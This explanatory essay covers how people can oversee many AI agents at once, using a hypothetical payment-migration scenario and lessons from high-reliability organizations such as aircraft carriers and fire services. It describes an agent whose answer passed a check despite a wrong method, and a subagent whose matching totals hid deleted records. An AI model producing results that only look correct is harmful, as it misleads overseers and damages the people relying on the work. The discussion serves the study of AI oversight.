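# Human oversight of many AI agents: how to divide authority across people and levels

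## What does it take for people to oversee many AI agents at once?

Human oversight of AI agents is the work of understanding, stopping and correcting what they do on someone's behalf, and an *overseer* is a person whose job is any part of that work. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as running in a loop. A language model plans the next step, the software around it carries the step out (running a command, say, or editing a file), and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Because the loop lets an agent change its approach midway, nobody can know at the start exactly what it will do.

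Some organizations already run many agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive agent hours at Anthropic, an AI company, outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Agents designed to work together are less common. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found such systems rare outside coding, where commercial tools start extra agents to work on parts of a job in parallel.

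There is little agreement on how to arrange such a group, though the arrangement matters a good deal. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, set agents running on a single model to work on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases solved 78%. (That is a measure of output. Whether a person could have followed or stopped the work is a separate matter.)

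### How agents share a task

Usually one agent, the *orchestrator*, splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, its *subagents*. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models delegate, the widely used coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support this arrangement. *SwarmBench* (2026), a similar test, scores orchestrators on how well they break up the task, assign the parts and combine the results.

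The orchestrator breaks the job into subtasks itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this pattern for open-ended jobs, where designers cannot list the subtasks beforehand because the agent has to look at the material first. The person who starts such a job therefore agrees to a goal before the orchestrator has listed the actions.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) gives a well-documented case of delegation, from a project in which agents rewrote a body of mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each subagent ran in isolation and could not see the orchestrator's conversation. It had only the instructions, background notes and files that the orchestrator chose to pass on. Subagents working in parallel received separate sets of files by convention, but the software did not enforce this separation.

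Combining the agents' work also loses information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the overall design. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects the design, the orchestrator must recognize that it matters and pass it on. Critical details often get lost after several such handoffs. In longer jobs, worker agents may keep running across assignments, which lets each build up knowledge of its own part. But they cannot easily share what they find, and two working on the same database can unknowingly make incompatible changes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly describes agents as cooperating efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but having trouble when they must deal with one another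 as long-lived peers. Someone overseeing 40 agents therefore has to monitor how they interact as well as the work each one does.

### Forty agents and a payment database

Suppose a company uses 40 agents, an orchestrator and 39 subagents, to move its payment records from an old database to a new one. Each subagent takes a batch of customers, copies their records across, removes duplicates and compares the totals in the two databases. If the totals match, it deletes the batch from the old database so that no customer is billed twice.

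Four people inside the company have some authority over this work.

| Person | Knows best | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the agents were told to do and what they are reporting | Start the work, answer the agents' requests, change their instructions |
| Database owner | What the payment records mean and which ones look odd but are correct | Refuse changes to the database, restore a backup |
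| Security lead | Which systems the agents can reach, and what an intrusion looks like | Revoke the agents' logins |
| Executive | What a delay or a day without payments would cost the business | Postpone or cancel the move, accept a risk on the company's behalf |

The security lead is one example of a specialist. A company lawyer who knows how long payment records must be kept would be in much the same position. A regulator outside the company can demand records and explanations but will mostly hear of a problem after it has happened. This kind of arrangement, in which people at several levels each hold defined powers over the same work, is called *layered authority*.

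This is the easy case by Reid and colleagues' standards, because a single organization governs every agent. No agents from suppliers or customers take part, and the company can apply every control itself. Even so, they expect human oversight to be strained by the volume of activity and by reasoning scattered across many agents' records.

### What an approval is worth

The company adds an *approval gate*, a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. The operator has to click Approve before any subagent deletes a batch. Whether this is meaningful oversight depends on the definition, and the most useful one comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They use the word "effective" and treat "meaningful" as a synonym. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can serve that purpose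 if and only if four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator with an Approve button can still fail to meet any of them.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. If the operator clicks Reject but the orchestrator treats the rejection as an error and gives the same deletion to another subagent, the operator has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. Unattractive options still count, so halting the whole migration is a real choice even though it would be expensive.

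Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision, even if that knowledge is imperfect. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Suppose that subagent 17 asks to delete its batch and reports that the totals match. They do match, but the subagent left some refunds out of both totals. This company pays some refunds in two equal instalments, and the subagent mistook the second instalment of each pair for a duplicate. The operator doesn't know about paired refunds, so they see nothing wrong with the report and approve deleting the only correct record.

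The definition requires self-control, meaning that the person can decide on any available course of action and then follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can take that away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Someone handling a subagent's three-hundredth request of the night may click without really deciding. Reliable agents make this worse, since it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right.

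A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. An operator whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday may see the problem, have the power to stop it and click Approve anyway. Much smaller incentives can have the same effect. If rejecting requires a written report and approving requires nothing, some people will approve things they would have trouble defending.

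Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the requirements for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Some experimental evidence supports a link between choice, knowledge and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. But the finding concerns what people felt, and it doesn't establish that those with a choice were better at preventing crashes.

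### Before, during and after the work

People can also step in at points other than an approval gate. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes some of these points, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team was testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

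*Steering* happens before the run. People set the goal, supply context, and limit which files or services the agent may use and how much it may spend. The laboratory team argued over how detailed the instructions should be. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more computation and so cost more. Outside a test, it is fine to put the solution in the prompt, but someone has to know it first. The operator of the payment migration could have added a sentence about paired refunds, but nobody had mentioned them.

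*Approval* comes just before a particular action, and the agent waits for it. Passi and Singh classify approval gates as real-time monitoring, but the two are worth separating because an agent keeps working while it is being monitored.

*Monitoring* means watching the work as it happens, with the chance to interrupt. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, had a quick check for a task in which the agent had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. He could check this without reading the agent's log. But he also described an error that the plot can miss. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data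 between these programming languages without adjusting for this will shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible.

*Audit* takes place after the run. In another task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the answer alone would have passed it. When the team went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", which also describes Subagent 17's matching totals.

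Auditing of this sort takes expertise and time, and more agents produce more text to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five agents of the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

The study is good evidence that a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, and that it takes someone who knows the field to notice. It is weaker evidence about live supervision, because the laboratory team ran prepared tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching its agents continuously. No payments were going wrong in the meantime. We also can't estimate from a few cases at one laboratory how often such errors occur.

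Passi and Singh write that oversight needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Their list overlaps with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues but gives less attention to the overseer's state of mind or motives. Their main point is that intervention depends on the other three. Many of the agent systems they looked at have pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easy to build, but offer much less help in working out what the agent has done.

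### Knowledge, authority and time

Suppose subagent 17's request arrives at 2:10 a.m. The operator is awake and has the *authority to permit*, the power to let a consequential action go ahead, but doesn't know about paired refunds. The database owner knows about them but is asleep. The security lead could cut off all 40 agents by revoking their logins, but sees only valid logins being used normally. The executive could cancel the whole operation but won't hear about the request until nine.

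The central difficulty in overseeing many agents at once is that knowledge, authority and the time to act often lie with different people. Together, the company's staff meet the four conditions, but no single person meets them all at ten past two. The definition by Sterz and colleagues lets several people share responsibility when each meets the conditions individually. For simplicity, it leaves out groups like this one, which meet them only collectively, though Sterz and colleagues think it could be extended to include them.

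The gap does more harm when there are many agents and they act quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that agents started from the same specification can all repeat the same flaw. If subagent 17 mistakes refunds for duplicates, the other 38 subagents, working from the same instructions, quite possibly do too.

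Each way of bringing the missing pieces together has a drawback. The operator can *escalate*, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, but the deletions then have to wait until the database owner wakes up. The database owner can take over the approvals, but would then spend the night reading requests from 39 subagents. Or the company can give the operator the *authority to stop*, the power to halt work without asking permission first. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have this authority, along with the power to roll actions back, so that they can intervene as well as approve. Passi and Singh want organizations to specify who can halt the agents, revoke their credentials and inspect their records, since otherwise the person directly overseeing the agents may be blamed for a failure that began elsewhere. The operator needs to know less to stop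 work than to approve it, because a suspicion is enough reason to stop. But a stop halfway through the migration leaves some customers' payment records in the old database and the rest in the new one, and someone has to know whether the company can take payments in that state.

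## How do high-reliability organizations divide authority, and does it prevent accidents?

Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers had to cope with this separation of knowledge, authority and time long before AI agents existed. The sailor who notices a loose tool on a flight deck may be 19 years old and a few weeks into the job, while the officer who planned the day's flying is elsewhere on the ship and the next aircraft is about to land. Researchers use the term *high-reliability organization* for a place like this, which runs hazardous, complex operations with very few serious accidents. Many of them credit that record to the way the organization divides authority. The field studies describe this division well, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

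### Watching organizations that had not failed

Research on high-reliability organizations began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts and their colleague Gene Rochlin. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group started with organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not. People who study disasters usually start with an accident instead. The group chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that ran both a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

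The researchers began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced much the same problems. After that, the researchers mostly watched. Roberts writes that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because a researcher has to know roughly what is going on before writing a good question. By the time Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts published *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they had followed the *Carl Vinson* and the USS *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts had also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier. The early findings about carriers therefore come from long visits to a couple of ships by researchers who were not sailors and who warned that they had seen only a few aspects of the work.

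Rochlin and colleagues doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task that flight operations require, or how all the tasks fit together. Manuals covered the individual jobs in detail but barely covered how to combine them. The Navy tried to install a computer system on the *Carl Vinson* that needed nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations, but found that knowledge almost impossible to collect. About half of the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. A captain therefore had to authorize flights without understanding everything they involved.

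### Who may stop the flying

Flight operations on an aircraft carrier were far more collegial than the researchers expected. Because the carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, they had expected salutes and a constant series of formal orders. Events on the deck can move too quickly for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranked sailor can suspend flight operations immediately without a superior's approval, and under the right circumstances is obliged to. Superiors may later review or criticize the decision, but they don't penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly acknowledge one who was right.

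Sailors need a duty to stop the flying as well as the power to do so. A sailor who is merely allowed to stop it has to weigh the embarrassment of a false alarm against a danger they aren't sure about, whereas one who has a duty to stop it has less explaining to do. The payment operator who had to write a report for every rejection had the opposite incentive. In a well-known case, a sailor reported a lost tool, and all the aircraft were grounded because a stray tool can wreck a jet engine. The sailor received a commendation for the report. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of later work on these organizations, gives this as an example of rewarding people who report their own mistakes.

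Many people hold this authority, but its scope is narrow. It lets a deck sailor halt flying but not decide what flies the next day. Officers from many units settle that by arguing, in person and by phone, over how to balance the mission against training, maintenance, weapons loading and deck space. Each officer resists demands that would make their own unit less safe, while pressing other units for as much support as possible. They appeal to higher rank only when they reach an impasse, which is rare.

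Rank still helps the informal process run smoothly, according to Rochlin and colleagues, because everyone knows where they stand and has little to gain by fighting over it. Officers of the same rank compete for good ratings, but all of them suffer if their unit performs badly, and the researchers seldom saw anyone hoard information. Senior people also watch junior ones. In the Combat Direction Center, where the crew directs the ship's fighting, relatively junior officers nominally make crucial decisions, while others are "just watching" and can take over a task if someone falters.

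These practices did not extend to the whole ship. The navigation bridge was run more traditionally, and Roberts thought the flight deck's rule about stopping would help there too. The *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and the researchers suspected that an unusually difficult exercise was partly to blame. They do not say that anyone saw the rock and kept quiet, so the grounding is little evidence for or against the rule. But it does mean that the flight deck's safety record can't stand for the whole ship's.

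### A million settings

The most impressive numbers are for arresting gear, the machinery that stops an aircraft when its tailhook catches a cable on the deck. The crew has to adjust it for each aircraft's weight and speed. Setting it for too heavy an aircraft can pull the tailhook out, while setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

Each landing requires setting four arresting-gear engines, and a busy day can involve between six hundred and a thousand settings. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening while the crew sets the engines, and two other stations repeat the settings aloud. Experienced listeners barely follow the words but listen for anything that departs from the usual pattern and react to it almost at once.

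In April 1987 the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing, which corresponds to about a million arresting-gear settings. Rochlin and colleagues found no recorded case in which a wrong setting had caused the loss of an aircraft on the ship. If the settings are independent, that record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true loss rate from zero to about three per million settings. Across the whole fleet, experienced sailors recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years. The researchers estimated that about one setting in a million had an uncorrected, consequential error.

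The arrangement of the checks probably matters more than the number of people checking. The four engines sit in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand, so a tired sailor can get only one wrong. All four can be wrong only if the mistake comes from the tower that directs them, and the Navy put further independent checks there. This arrangement guards against *correlated errors*, mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same cases. A dozen people who all copy a wrong weight from the same list would provide much less protection than a dozen who check it independently.

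However, the Navy did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many mistakes the listeners caught. Very few errors got through, but we can't tell how much of that was due to careful setting and how much to careful checking. The settings are also easier to check than a decision about whether to fly in worsening weather, because each aircraft has a correct setting that people can state in advance and compare with the dial.

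### Three ways of deciding

The fullest account of how authority shifts on these ships, and in the control rooms, is La Porte and Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They describe three patterns of authority, which the same people use at different times. (An officer on an admiral's staff had suggested something similar to the Berkeley team, comparing the patterns to overlays placed on the formal organization as the task required.)

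High-reliability organizations spend most of their time in a routine mode, in which people follow standard procedures and do what their superiors tell them. A visitor on a quiet day would see an ordinary bureaucracy and might doubt that it ever worked differently.

When the work speeds up, authority shifts to the people with the relevant skill. During heavy flying, a chief petty officer (a senior enlisted specialist, often with many years in one trade) may in effect direct officers who outrank them. The officers keep their rank but defer to the person who knows the job until the pace slows. Everybody also talks more, because conditions change faster than orders can travel.

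Air traffic control works this way without a military hierarchy. Each controller is responsible for the aircraft in one sector, a block of airspace. When a change in the wind forces an airport to reverse the direction of its landings, a dozen aircraft already lined up for one end of the runway may have to go round to the other. Colleagues who are free come and stand behind the controller, watch the same screen, and point out conflicts the controller may have missed, usually as a question or a suggestion. They may also take over part of the job, such as phoning the neighboring sectors, but the controller remains in charge of the aircraft. If the traffic is still too heavy, the controller can instruct arriving aircraft to circle at separate altitudes until there is room for them.

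Decisions can pass from the most senior person to the most skilled one only if there is time for the skilled person to arrive. Air traffic controllers can gain that time by putting an aircraft in a holding pattern, where it burns fuel and delays its passengers but can stay safely for a good while. A problem that needed an answer in thirty seconds can then wait ten minutes, long enough for an expert to walk across the room.

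La Porte and Consolini describe the organization changing again in an emergency, in a way that differs from what most people have heard about their work. When there is a fire on the flight deck, everyone goes to a role they were assigned beforehand and have rehearsed many times, rather than looking for the most knowledgeable person present. They start this scripted response at a particular signal, which they have learned to recognize without discussion. Expertise went into writing the script and training people to follow it, but during the fire people defer very little to anyone.

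Popular summaries usually leave this out. MRO's *Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022) reduces the idea to "authority follows expertise" and doesn't mention tempo. Even Roberts, in her later history of the field, repeats a summary in which decisions go to the people with expertise "in emergencies and high-tempo operations". That description may fit an emergency that unfolds over hours, like a large wildfire, but it is a poor guide to one that takes seconds. Working out who knows most takes time, and fifty people who each defer to a different expert will get in one another's way.

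Decision-making on the ships was less orderly than the three modes suggest. Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, observed two nuclear-powered carriers and found that the way people made decisions changed often. Men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. Who decided depended partly on technical complexity, the chance of a rare catastrophe, and less tangible matters such as whom the organization would hold accountable. In *HRO Has Prominent History*, written for anesthetists, Roberts (2003) concludes from this study that a decision should move down to the lowest level consistent with carrying it out.

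She also gives a case in which the rule failed. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it, killing nine people. According to Roberts, a sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. It is hard to write a rule that will make a junior technician contradict a confident captain in front of visitors, and civilian guests were aboard that day. The flight deck has an advantage because junior people there regularly stop the work and see what happens to others who do.

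### From field notes to five principles

By the end of the 1990s these observations had turned into something closer to a doctrine. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies in a 1999 paper and asked what people in reliable organizations do from moment to moment. The Field Guide's summary lists five processes, which practitioners now usually call principles:

- *Preoccupation with failure*: people treat a lapse or a near miss as information about the health of the whole system, and treat a long run of success as a reason to worry about complacency.
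- *Reluctance to simplify*: they keep several interpretations of a situation alive and double-check one another's.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: they maintain a shared picture of what is happening at the moment, which takes effort.
- *Commitment to resilience*: they prepare to contain and recover from surprises that they failed to anticipate, often through informal groups that form around a problem and dissolve when it has passed.
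- *Deference to expertise*: they let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe changed the name of the last of these from the clumsier "underspecification of structures" to "deference to expertise" when they wrote a book for managers. An underspecified structure leaves open who will decide, so that a problem can go to the people who know most about it. "Deference to expertise" sounds more like an instruction to a boss to listen to the staff, which is good advice but gives much less guidance on how to set up an organization. Neither version gives much guidance on scripted emergencies.

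The list also gives no way to identify the expert. That is relatively easy on a flight deck, where chiefs have visible seniority in a trade and others have watched them work. It is harder when the problem is new, or when two specialists each understand half of it. Roberts describes a partial answer from the Michigan researchers around Weick, which is that different people know different parts of the story and the organization has to combine them.

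### How fire services build a chain of command

A carrier has a strong hierarchy that has to loosen when work speeds up, but several fire departments arriving at the same wildfire may have no common hierarchy. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* recounts that major wildfires in California in the 1970s brought together agencies that did not usually cooperate and that competed for scarce supplies. They had no clearly identifiable leader and no basic structure for a chain of command. California responded with the incident command system.

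Under this system, one person, the *incident lead* (fire services say "incident commander"), directs the emergency response. The first officer to arrive takes the role, however junior. If a more senior officer arrives and wants it, the two make an explicit handover and announce it, so that crews always know whose orders to follow. Other roles, such as operations, planning and supplies, are defined from the start, and the incident lead fills them as the fire grows. Each person reports to only one supervisor.

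Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a fire department that used the incident command system and found it remarkably flexible for a bureaucracy. They attributed this partly to its structure, which firefighters can extend, shrink or rebuild while they work. If an apparent garage fire turns out to involve hazardous chemicals, for example, they reorganize entirely around the new problem. Authority can also shift temporarily to someone with the relevant expertise, so a firefighter who knows about chemicals may make the key decisions while the incident lead keeps the formal position. Crews may improvise as long as they stay within the overall plan and others know what they are doing. The department also works to keep everyone's understanding of the fire consistent, for instance through a briefing at every change of command.

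The fire service separates command from expertise and lets only expertise move freely. If authority literally followed expertise, it would move every time somebody knew better, and crews would lose track of who was in charge. The separation avoids this problem.

The command structure also has drawbacks. FireRescue1, a trade publication, reports a warning from Bigley and Roberts that leaders can fill positions on the chart by reflex, taking people away from the fire until the structure has used up the crews it was meant to direct. The same article describes officers who undermine the incident lead by correcting them over the radio or giving orders directly to crews. In both cases, senior people fail to hold back, and formal rules can only partly prevent this.

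### The argument that accidents are normal

La Porte and Consolini's title, a joke about things that work in practice but not in theory, was aimed largely at the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them. His argument, which Roberto (2007) sets out in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, depends on two properties of a system.

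One property is interactive complexity. In a nuclear plant, a single failure can have several effects in different subsystems, some of which operators can't see. On an assembly line, by contrast, a broken machine holds up the next station, and the cause is obvious. The other property is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly forces changes elsewhere. Tightly coupled processes have to run in a fixed order and on a fixed schedule, with little slack and usually only one way to reach the goal. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Backup systems help against single failures, but much less against several that interact.

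Perrow built the theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water from the reactor, but the instruments led operators to think there was too much water. Their training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system, a sensible rule that wasn't written for this situation, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

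Perrow argued that a complex system needs decentralized control, because only the people close to a strange failure have a chance of working out what it is, whereas a tightly coupled system needs centralized control, because there is no time for discussion and everyone's actions have to fit together. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, and Perrow thought no organization could supply both at once.

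The Berkeley researchers answer that an organization can use centralized and decentralized control at different times. Senior people can make the decisions in quiet periods, and the most skilled people can make them in busy ones. In a fire, sailors follow a script that contains the central decisions, so each of them can act without waiting for orders. I think this is the best idea in the literature on high reliability, and it answers the claim that the two forms of control can't coexist. But it doesn't eliminate Perrow's worst case, an unfamiliar emergency that moves quickly. There is no time to find the expert and no script to follow, because a script covers only an emergency that somebody imagined. Nobody had imagined the one that the operators at Three Mile Island faced.

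Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld went further and argued that mindful behavior changes the system itself. In their view, people who keep questioning what they see understand more of the system's complexity, and people willing to interrupt a process loosen its coupling. Holding patterns illustrate the second claim, but they require airspace designed with room for them. It isn't clear that vigilance could loosen a reactor's coupling as much.

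### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two theories on a case that seemed to favor high-reliability theory. The United States had handled thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental detonation or an accidental war. It had disciplined personnel, plenty of money and many layers of safeguards. Sagan examined the records to see how close the country had come to either kind of accident.

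He found many near misses. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. They were heading for the runway when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop.

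Sagan sees the episode as support for Perrow. The connected alarms were meant to make the bases safer, but they carried a false warning from one state to another. He later developed this into a general argument about how redundancy can backfire. In contrast to how the flight deck treats mistaken stops, he also found that organizations had played down or concealed such incidents to avoid blame, and so had learned little from them.

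A Berkeley researcher could fairly point out that the aircraft stayed on the ground because someone on the spot had the knowledge and nerve to intervene. La Porte replied to Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), objecting that Sagan had attributed to the Berkeley group a theory it never held. The group had described how certain organizations achieved unusual reliability, but had not claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. La Porte saw the two bodies of work as largely complementary, since one explains why such systems are dangerous and the other explains what it takes to run them despite the danger.

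That reply seems right about what the researchers wrote. But if the studies only describe practices, a manager who copies those practices to prevent accidents is relying on a causal claim that the researchers declined to make.

Accident counts also can't easily settle the disagreement. Perrow uses "normal" to mean built into the system, and a normal accident may still be rare, so twenty years without one is compatible with his theory. When the *Greeneville* sank the fishing boat, Roberts attributed the accident to the culture aboard changing within hours from that of a high-reliability organization to that of a low-reliability one. That may be right, but if an organization stops counting as high-reliability whenever it has an accident, then high-reliability organizations have no accidents by definition, and their record can't show what prevents them.

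### The trouble with studying success

The method's main weakness, which Roberts acknowledges, is that most research of this kind still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that it studies organizations that researchers already consider reliable. To find out whether letting junior sailors stop work prevents accidents, researchers would want to compare ships that allow it with similar ships that don't. The Berkeley team had no unreliable carriers to study, so any practice their organizations shared, such as cross-checks, might be equally common in organizations that have serious accidents.

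She also repeats a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an army officer inspecting a gun crew just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody could say why. A veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses. Roberts says that reliable organizations probably also have habits that have outlived their purpose, and that researchers who knew little of the organizations' history could not spot them.

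Researchers also disagree about which organizations count as high-reliability. Rochlin proposed criteria in 1993, including that the organization must keep up a high level of service as well as safety, and that it can't learn by trial and error because it may not get another trial after the first error. Later authors have used looser criteria. The Health Foundation's *High reliability organisations* (2011), a review for British health services, lists a "positive safety culture" and "highly trained and well-rewarded staff" among the key characteristics. Those may well be causes of safety, but if they are part of the definition, we learn nothing by finding them in a high-reliability organization.

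Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents involving software, and her colleagues raise a different objection. They doubt that the Berkeley cases were hard cases. Roberto reports the argument of Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004) that engineers deliberately designed American air traffic control to be loosely coupled, so that trouble in one sector or on one flight is unlikely to endanger others. Rochlin and colleagues had similarly written that controllers keep a wide safety margin by using fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. If so, air traffic control shows that one can avoid building a system of Perrow's dangerous type, which both Perrow and his critics could accept, rather than that good organization can make such a system safe.

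How tightly a system is coupled may also change over time. Scott Snook, who studied the 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, couldn't place the operation in Perrow's scheme because its coupling kept changing. Roberto concludes that we should ask how a loosely coupled system becomes a tightly coupled one. For example, an air traffic control room would become more tightly coupled if it ran out of space for holding patterns.

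Leveson's group also distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as designed for touchdown, while the craft was still well above the surface.

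People can also cause this kind of failure when each makes a decision that is reasonable given what they know, but the decisions are dangerous in combination. This is a serious problem for the advice to push decisions downward, because the person closest to the work often sees the least of the rest of the system. A technician who disconnects an overloaded power line protects that line but shifts its load onto the neighboring ones. The flight deck largely avoids this problem, at least in peacetime, because stopping usually makes the whole deck safer and the aircraft already in the air have some fuel to spare. I expect that giving everyone the right to stop operations works best under these conditions and requires more central coordination elsewhere.

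### What the ships had that others lack

Aircraft carriers do not fully fit the common criticism that high-reliability organizations benefited from unusual conditions: stable technology, long training and ample money. Their crews were young, and many had never seen an aircraft close up before they came aboard. Over the decades the Navy replaced propeller aircraft with jets and straight decks with angled ones, and crews learned the new procedures at sea because they had nowhere else to practice.

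The crews trained constantly. Nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving chiefs carried knowledge from ship to ship. Rochlin and colleagues credit the turnover with some of the reliability, since newcomers kept questioning procedures that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed, but the researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher. This is only one ship, but it is one of the few cases in the study where the researchers could observe the effect of a changed condition.

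The Navy was also slow to change anything that worked. Sailors used grease pencils to record data from sophisticated radar, and they set the arresting gear by hand. Units adopted a new method once somebody had shown at sea that it was better.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Some of the practices depend on having more people than the task strictly needs, including those who are "just watching", and on running units below capacity so that one can absorb another's work. Both can look wasteful. Rochlin and colleagues conclude that carriers need a certain minimum budget, and they had a reason to favor that conclusion, since they were writing in the Navy's own journal for an audience they call their "gracious host". It may still be true. An organization that adopts the right to stop work but cuts the spare staff has copied only the less expensive practice.

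### Evidence from hospitals

Unlike the Navy, hospitals offer researchers many similar units with different results. According to *What do we really know about HROs*, a search will turn up several thousand papers, but much is still unresolved. Few of those papers measure whether the practices reduce harm.

In *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007), Vogus and Sutcliffe wrote a nine-item questionnaire about behaviors that the five principles describe, such as discussing mistakes and pooling expertise in a crisis. They gave it to 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 American hospitals. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls.

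This study compares more and less "mindful" units, which is a clear advance on studying only the successful ones, but it shows only a correlation. A well-staffed unit with a good manager might have both more mindful nurses and fewer falls, without either causing the other. The questionnaire also measures all the principles together, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, comes from who makes the decisions.

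Reported errors are also an unreliable measure. The Field Guide mentions a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported *more* errors, because staff felt able to admit them. Vogus and Sutcliffe's figures may understate the benefit if mindful units are also more open, but they overstate it if some nurses praise their unit and don't report its mistakes. Falls are harder to hide than wrong doses, so the result for falls is somewhat more convincing.

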